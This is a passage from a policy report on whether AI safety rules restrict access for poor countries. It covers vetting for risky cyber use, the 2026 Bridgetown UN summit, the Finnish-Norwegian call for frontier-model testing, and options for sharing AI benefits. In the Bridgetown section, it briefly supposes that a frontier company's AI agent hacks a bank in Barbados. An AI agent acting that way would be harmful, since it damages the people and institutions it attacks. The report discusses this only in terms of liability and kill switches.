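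A nationality check excludes people of the wrong nationality even if their documents are in order. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the June order by asking for proof of American citizenship or residence, every Malawian abroad would have failed, and so would some Americans. The Brennan Center for Justice, a New York legal institute, estimated in 2024 that more than 20 million American citizens of voting age could not readily find proof of their citizenship.

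Companies can avoid most of these problems by checking only the people who want to use an AI's dangerous abilities. In its guide to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic tells developers that they don't need approval to write secure code or fix known problems, but may need it for work such as testing whether an attack succeeds. Organisations with business accounts can apply for any of three levels of access, and people on several paid subscriptions can apply for one of them.

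This kind of vetting comes closest to sorting people by income, though not by design. A security student in Lilongwe who uses the free service would first have to buy a subscription, which few Malawians can afford. Anthropic could let universities or national cyber-response teams vouch for such people at no charge. If checks applied only to risky work, everyone else in Malawi would need no documents. Where a charity runs a health service over WhatsApp, Anthropic can check the charity once, without checking the mothers who use the service.

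## What developing countries ask for, and proposals to share benefits

In the main international statements of 2026, governments of developing countries usually asked for both safety rules and wider access to AI. They rarely argued, as Kratsios did in New Delhi, that safety work keeps AI from their people. But the governments that spoke most were seldom the poorest, and researchers know little about what people in low-income countries think.

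### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. António Guterres asked UN members to agree "within the next year" on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). He wants the framework to include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these measures into practice, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

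The framework would not be binding. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it was neither a treaty nor regulation, but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). If so, it could not force a clinic to stop using a chatbot. Guterres went further, saying that AI models cannot evolve faster than the capacity to control their safety. A government that applied this literally might have to slow frontier development. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push.

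Gill argued that poorer countries should get help because they can't respond when something goes wrong. He said high-income countries have 500 teams that deal with computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. At least 19 of the 25 low-income countries must therefore have none.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI can't protect its people (Xinhua's Chinese report on the summit). She agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. As a condition of buying a company's models, she also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to them in an emergency.

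A kill switch would help if a Barbadian hospital relied on a model that malfunctioned, but it would not stop an agent on a foreign server from attacking a Barbadian bank. Liability would cover such an attack, although a court in Barbados might struggle to make an American company pay.

The design of a liability rule also affects access. Suppose a company earns $480,000 a year in a small country, as in the earlier example of identity checks, and could owe $10 million if one bank there is hacked. If the company is liable only where it sells, its safest course is to stop selling in that country. If it is liable wherever its agents do damage, leaving would not end its liability.

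Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Guterres pointed to the UN panel's brief, which recommends that countries test models in their own languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A health ministry could use such tests to learn which tools to avoid, even if its government had no power over the companies that made them.

The summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Supporters of the development argument could endorse both requests.

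Microsoft's Brad Smith told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety," but that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. A government can act on both views by slowing the release of new frontier models while helping more people use existing ones.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Two months before Bridgetown, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states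 together when AI crosses certain levels of capability.

The leaders also promised to address the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI." Their only explanation of how they would do this was the line about expertise and evaluation.

The call began with 22 signatories, including the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries. Fifteen of those countries were high-income, and the other five (Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye) were middle-income. The United States, China and India were not among them. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

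The presidents of Kenya and South Africa thus endorsed mandatory testing, a rule we would expect them to oppose if the development argument were right. They gave up little by signing, since neither country has a frontier developer that would have to do the tests. Their signatures also don't show that Kenyan nurses or software companies agree with their president.

People who already wanted stronger rules received the call warmly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed world leaders' appeals at the UN that week but said the situation needed practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

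President Emmanuel Macron of France has a separate Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by the time of the summit. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. The EU could probably enforce such a condition, but a small country that tried it alone might lose access to the product.

### Positions around the UN dialogue

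The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

In May the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, published a policy brief on what it hoped the dialogue would achieve. Its main complaint was that AI governance is spread across too many forums, with overlapping agendas and sometimes contradictory rules, and that developing countries' priorities get overlooked. A ministry with two AI specialists can't send them to every summit. The South Centre wants the UN to bring this work together and build on the New Delhi summit, where speakers called for people in developing countries to help create AI instead of only using it.

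The South Centre treats safety as one item on a long list. The New Delhi declaration, which had 92 signatories by March, includes "secure and trusted AI" among its seven themes, alongside access to AI resources, skills and science. At the New Delhi summit, AI companies also voluntarily committed to studying how people use AI and to strengthening testing across languages and cultures.

Civil-society groups took a harder line. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes a joint statement that two networks from developing countries issued before the dialogue. The networks said that communities in the South supply badly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI without the power to shape it or benefit from it. They want developers to follow the precautionary principle, which roughly means acting against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive.

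The networks also asked for a global moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and remote biometric recognition. This is much stricter than anything in the Finnish and Norwegian call, but it would apply only to particular uses, such as facial recognition by police, and would not affect a chatbot used by a nurse.

At the same time, the networks want much more access to computing power, through a publicly run network of AI research centres that scientists from developing countries could use. They also want "common but differentiated responsibilities," a principle from climate negotiations under which every country has duties but rich ones do more. A compute threshold already works a little like this, since its duties fall almost entirely on companies in rich countries and China. The networks would also require rich countries to help pay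 for AI infrastructure in poor ones.

### Where these countries disagree

The governments of small island states have been among the most active. In September Geoffrey Hanley, the acting prime minister of St Kitts and Nevis, called for developing countries to have a meaningful role in shaping AI, according to ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation's *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future* (2026). A Bahamian minister, Sebastian Bastian, warned that access to AI will mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it (The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026)).

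The World Bank classes the Bahamas, Barbados and St Kitts and Nevis as high-income. Like Malawi, they have few experts and little influence over AI companies. But almost everyone in Barbados has electricity, so Mottley can reasonably spend more time on liability than a Malawian minister could.

Governments also differ over how strict AI rules should be. Kenya and South Africa endorsed mandatory testing, while El Salvador has designed its AI law to attract companies. Some governments would resist what their own civil society wants. Uganda's, for example, might not want to remove facial recognition from its police cameras.

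### What surveys can tell us

Most large surveys of attitudes to AI leave out low-income countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published results from 25 countries, none of them low-income. About half of Americans had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans. In India 89 percent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the survey. Indians don't seem hostile to regulation in general, but people can trust their government to regulate AI without supporting a particular rule.

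The Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll covers low-income countries. In 2021, 39 percent of people worldwide thought AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, and 28 percent thought it would mostly harm them. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have changed a good deal since.

Neither survey asked whether people would wait longer for AI if waiting made a disaster less likely, the choice at the centre of the balance premise. Politicians who say poor people want AI quickly, or want it strictly controlled, are mostly guessing.

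### Three reasons to share benefits

If a safety rule does cost poor countries something, rich governments and companies could compensate them instead of dropping the rule. Benefit sharing means arrangements that give countries without leading AI companies access to AI, computing power or the income from it. The fullest account comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three motives for it:

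- growth and better services in poorer countries
- self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs
- geopolitical aims, such as winning allies, opening markets or persuading other states to accept safety standards.

These motives can conflict. Free American chatbots in every Malawian school might help pupils learn, but they could also make the schools dependent on one foreign company, particularly if the deal barred the government from using a rival. An American official might favour the programme because it would create that dependence.

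Dennis and colleagues also consider whether benefit sharing is necessary. By early 2025 the leading chatbots were available in most countries, and prices for developers were falling quickly. But moderate use of a leading model through its developer service still cost about $18 a month, equal to 9 percent of average monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Markets may eventually close much of that gap, and a subsidy would be most useful until then.

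### Sharing access

Giving people access to existing models is the simplest option, because the recipients don't have to build anything. A company could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do for other products, and richer customers could cover the difference. If 20 million subscribers in rich countries each paid 25 cents more a month, the extra $5 million would fund a $19 monthly discount for about 260,000 people elsewhere.

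Governments could also subsidise access to AI, as donors do for vaccines, or lend buyers the money. The US Export-Import Bank has provided financing on a very small scale, approving nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

Discounts are easy to abuse, since an American can disguise their computer's location and pay the Malawian price. They also don't reach people who are offline. The security risk is lower if a company runs the model itself and can block people who misuse it. But this control also lets a company or government withdraw the service, as happened in June.

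Donors could instead pay for particular tools. In an advance market commitment, they promise to buy a product, such as an AI test for a neglected disease, if somebody develops one that works. A specialized tool carries less risk of misuse than a shared general-purpose model, because software that reads chest X-rays can't help anyone plan a cyberattack. The main danger is that donors choose a tool that clinics don't want.

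### Sharing computing power

States could also pool money for chips, much as European countries jointly fund the particle-physics laboratory CERN. At $25,000 a chip, the price used earlier, a regional pool of 1,000 chips would cost about $25 million, plus buildings and power. Running constantly, the chips would supply nearly 8.8 million chip-hours a year. The imaginary team in Kampala needed about 125 chip-hours to adapt an open-weight model to local text, so the pool could handle about 70,000 such jobs a year.

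The same pool could train a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold in under ten months, so its managers would need to know what people were using it for. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers classify their customers' work to detect the training of dangerous models. A simpler safeguard would be to limit each project to 100,000 chip-hours. That is 800 times what the Kampala team needed, but less than a sixtieth of what training a model at the EU threshold would take. Users could still get around the limit by combining their allowances.

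A pool is more likely to fail because nobody can use it well. Using the chips takes electricity, data and engineers, and engineers often leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. A pool for central Africa could also run into American export controls, because the Democratic Republic of Congo is under an arms embargo.

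Donors could instead rent computing power from an existing cloud company. They would avoid the cost of a building and could change how much they rent each year as demand became clearer. But a country that wants independence from foreign companies would lose much of the benefit it was seeking.

### Sharing income

Money is the most flexible thing to share. A family that receives cash can spend it on a phone, school fees or food, and may value any of these more than a chatbot subscription. Governments could tax AI companies and increase foreign aid, or companies could make payments themselves.

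The best-known proposal for companies is the Windfall Clause, under which an AI developer promises to donate part of its profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year, and the company promised 20 percent of anything above it, a profit of $1.5 trillion would produce $80 billion. That is about $130 for each person in low-income countries, or nearly three months' income for the average Malawian. But no company has ever made a profit of $1.1 trillion in a year, so the clause would pay nothing today.

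Promises to share money are easier to get before the money arrives, but they are also easier to abandon. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned any excess to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, after profits large enough to reach it had begun to look possible. Governments also have a poor record of keeping such promises. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target for foreign aid.

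Another proposal is a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally. It would pay out the most when AI was making the companies' owners rich, perhaps at the expense of workers in poor countries. But because recipients would share in the companies' profits, they would have a reason to oppose expensive safety rules. Money given to governments can be lost to corruption, while paying citizens directly would let foreign donors decide who in a country gets help.

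### Access in return for accepting safety rules

Benefit sharing could also be part of a bargain in which a country accepts safety rules in return for AI services, chips or money. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology while limiting the spread of weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to bombs.

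The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the bargain more general. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The Elders want a system for AI based on the treaty and the agency.

Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and far fewer have nuclear weapons than many officials feared in the 1960s. But India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined, then withdrew and built a bomb.

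Poor countries got useful but modest benefits. The agency helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle, by releasing sterile males. But South Africa is still the only country in sub-Saharan Africa with a nuclear power station.

AI would be harder to police than nuclear technology in some ways, because inspectors can count fuel rods but anyone can copy a file of model weights. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, much as a supplier can stop regular deliveries of reactor fuel.

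The poorest countries also have little to bargain with. A country that agrees not to build nuclear weapons may be giving up something it could have built, but Malawi couldn't train a frontier model anyway. Suppose an access programme is worth $20 million a year to Malawi and costs the United States $5 million, while the safety rules cost Malawi $2 million to apply. Malawi would gain $18 million by accepting, but if its compliance prevents only $1 million of harm to Americans, a self-interested American government won't make the offer. It would do better to bargain with the United Arab Emirates, which has the money and electricity to train dangerous models.

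Malawi could make some smaller contributions, such as reporting incidents and closing shell companies that buy chips for smugglers. A programme for the poorest countries would still depend partly on generosity.

Richer countries have a stronger position, but the form of the offer affects whether they stay out of an AI race. Suppose a government has a 10 percent chance of winning a race worth $100 billion to the winner, and competing costs $5 billion. Its expected gain from competing is $5 billion, so a guaranteed $8 billion should persuade it to stay out. If the leading country instead shares technology that raises the chance to 30 percent, the expected gain rises to $25 billion. Dennis and colleagues warn that some kinds of benefit sharing could intensify a race in this way.

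Enforcement also raises a moral problem, because if a government breaks the rules and loses access, its patients and pupils suffer for a decision they didn't make. A powerful state could also threaten to withdraw access to get concessions unrelated to safety. An agreement could reduce both dangers by exempting clinics and schools from penalties and letting an independent body decide when a country has broken the rules.

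### The sums pledged and the sums sought

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund for AI. The South Centre's brief says the fund would pay for digital skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, to give every country a minimum level of AI capacity. The fund was still a proposal at the time of the Bridgetown summit. The table compares it with some earlier commitments.

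| Source of the money | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's proposed fund | 2026 | $3 billion sought | AI capacity in developing countries |
| Microsoft and G42 | 2024 | $1 billion | Digital investment in Kenya |
| US government partnership | 2024 | $100 million | Training and access in developing countries |
| Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners | 2023 | £80 million (about $100 million) | AI for development in Africa |
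| Gates Foundation and two partners | 2026 | $60 million | Evaluations of medical AI |
| Gates Foundation and OpenAI | 2026 | $50 million | AI tools for clinics |

Apart from the Microsoft and G42 investment, which the companies presumably hope to profit from, these commitments total about $310 million. That is roughly a tenth of what Guterres wants, and none of it was for his fund. Some of the money may never have arrived. The Biden administration announced the American partnership four months before it left office, and the next administration cut foreign aid heavily.

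Three billion dollars is a small sum by the AI industry's standards. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every four weeks in the third quarter of 2026. The same sum divided among the more than six billion people in low- and middle-income countries would come to less than 50 cents each.

The money would go much further on things a whole country can use. One percent of the fund would pay for about 300 projects like Malawi's Chichewa recordings, if each cost the same. If a ten-person incident response team cost $300,000 a year, the 19 or more low-income countries without a team could each have one for a total of about $6 million a year.
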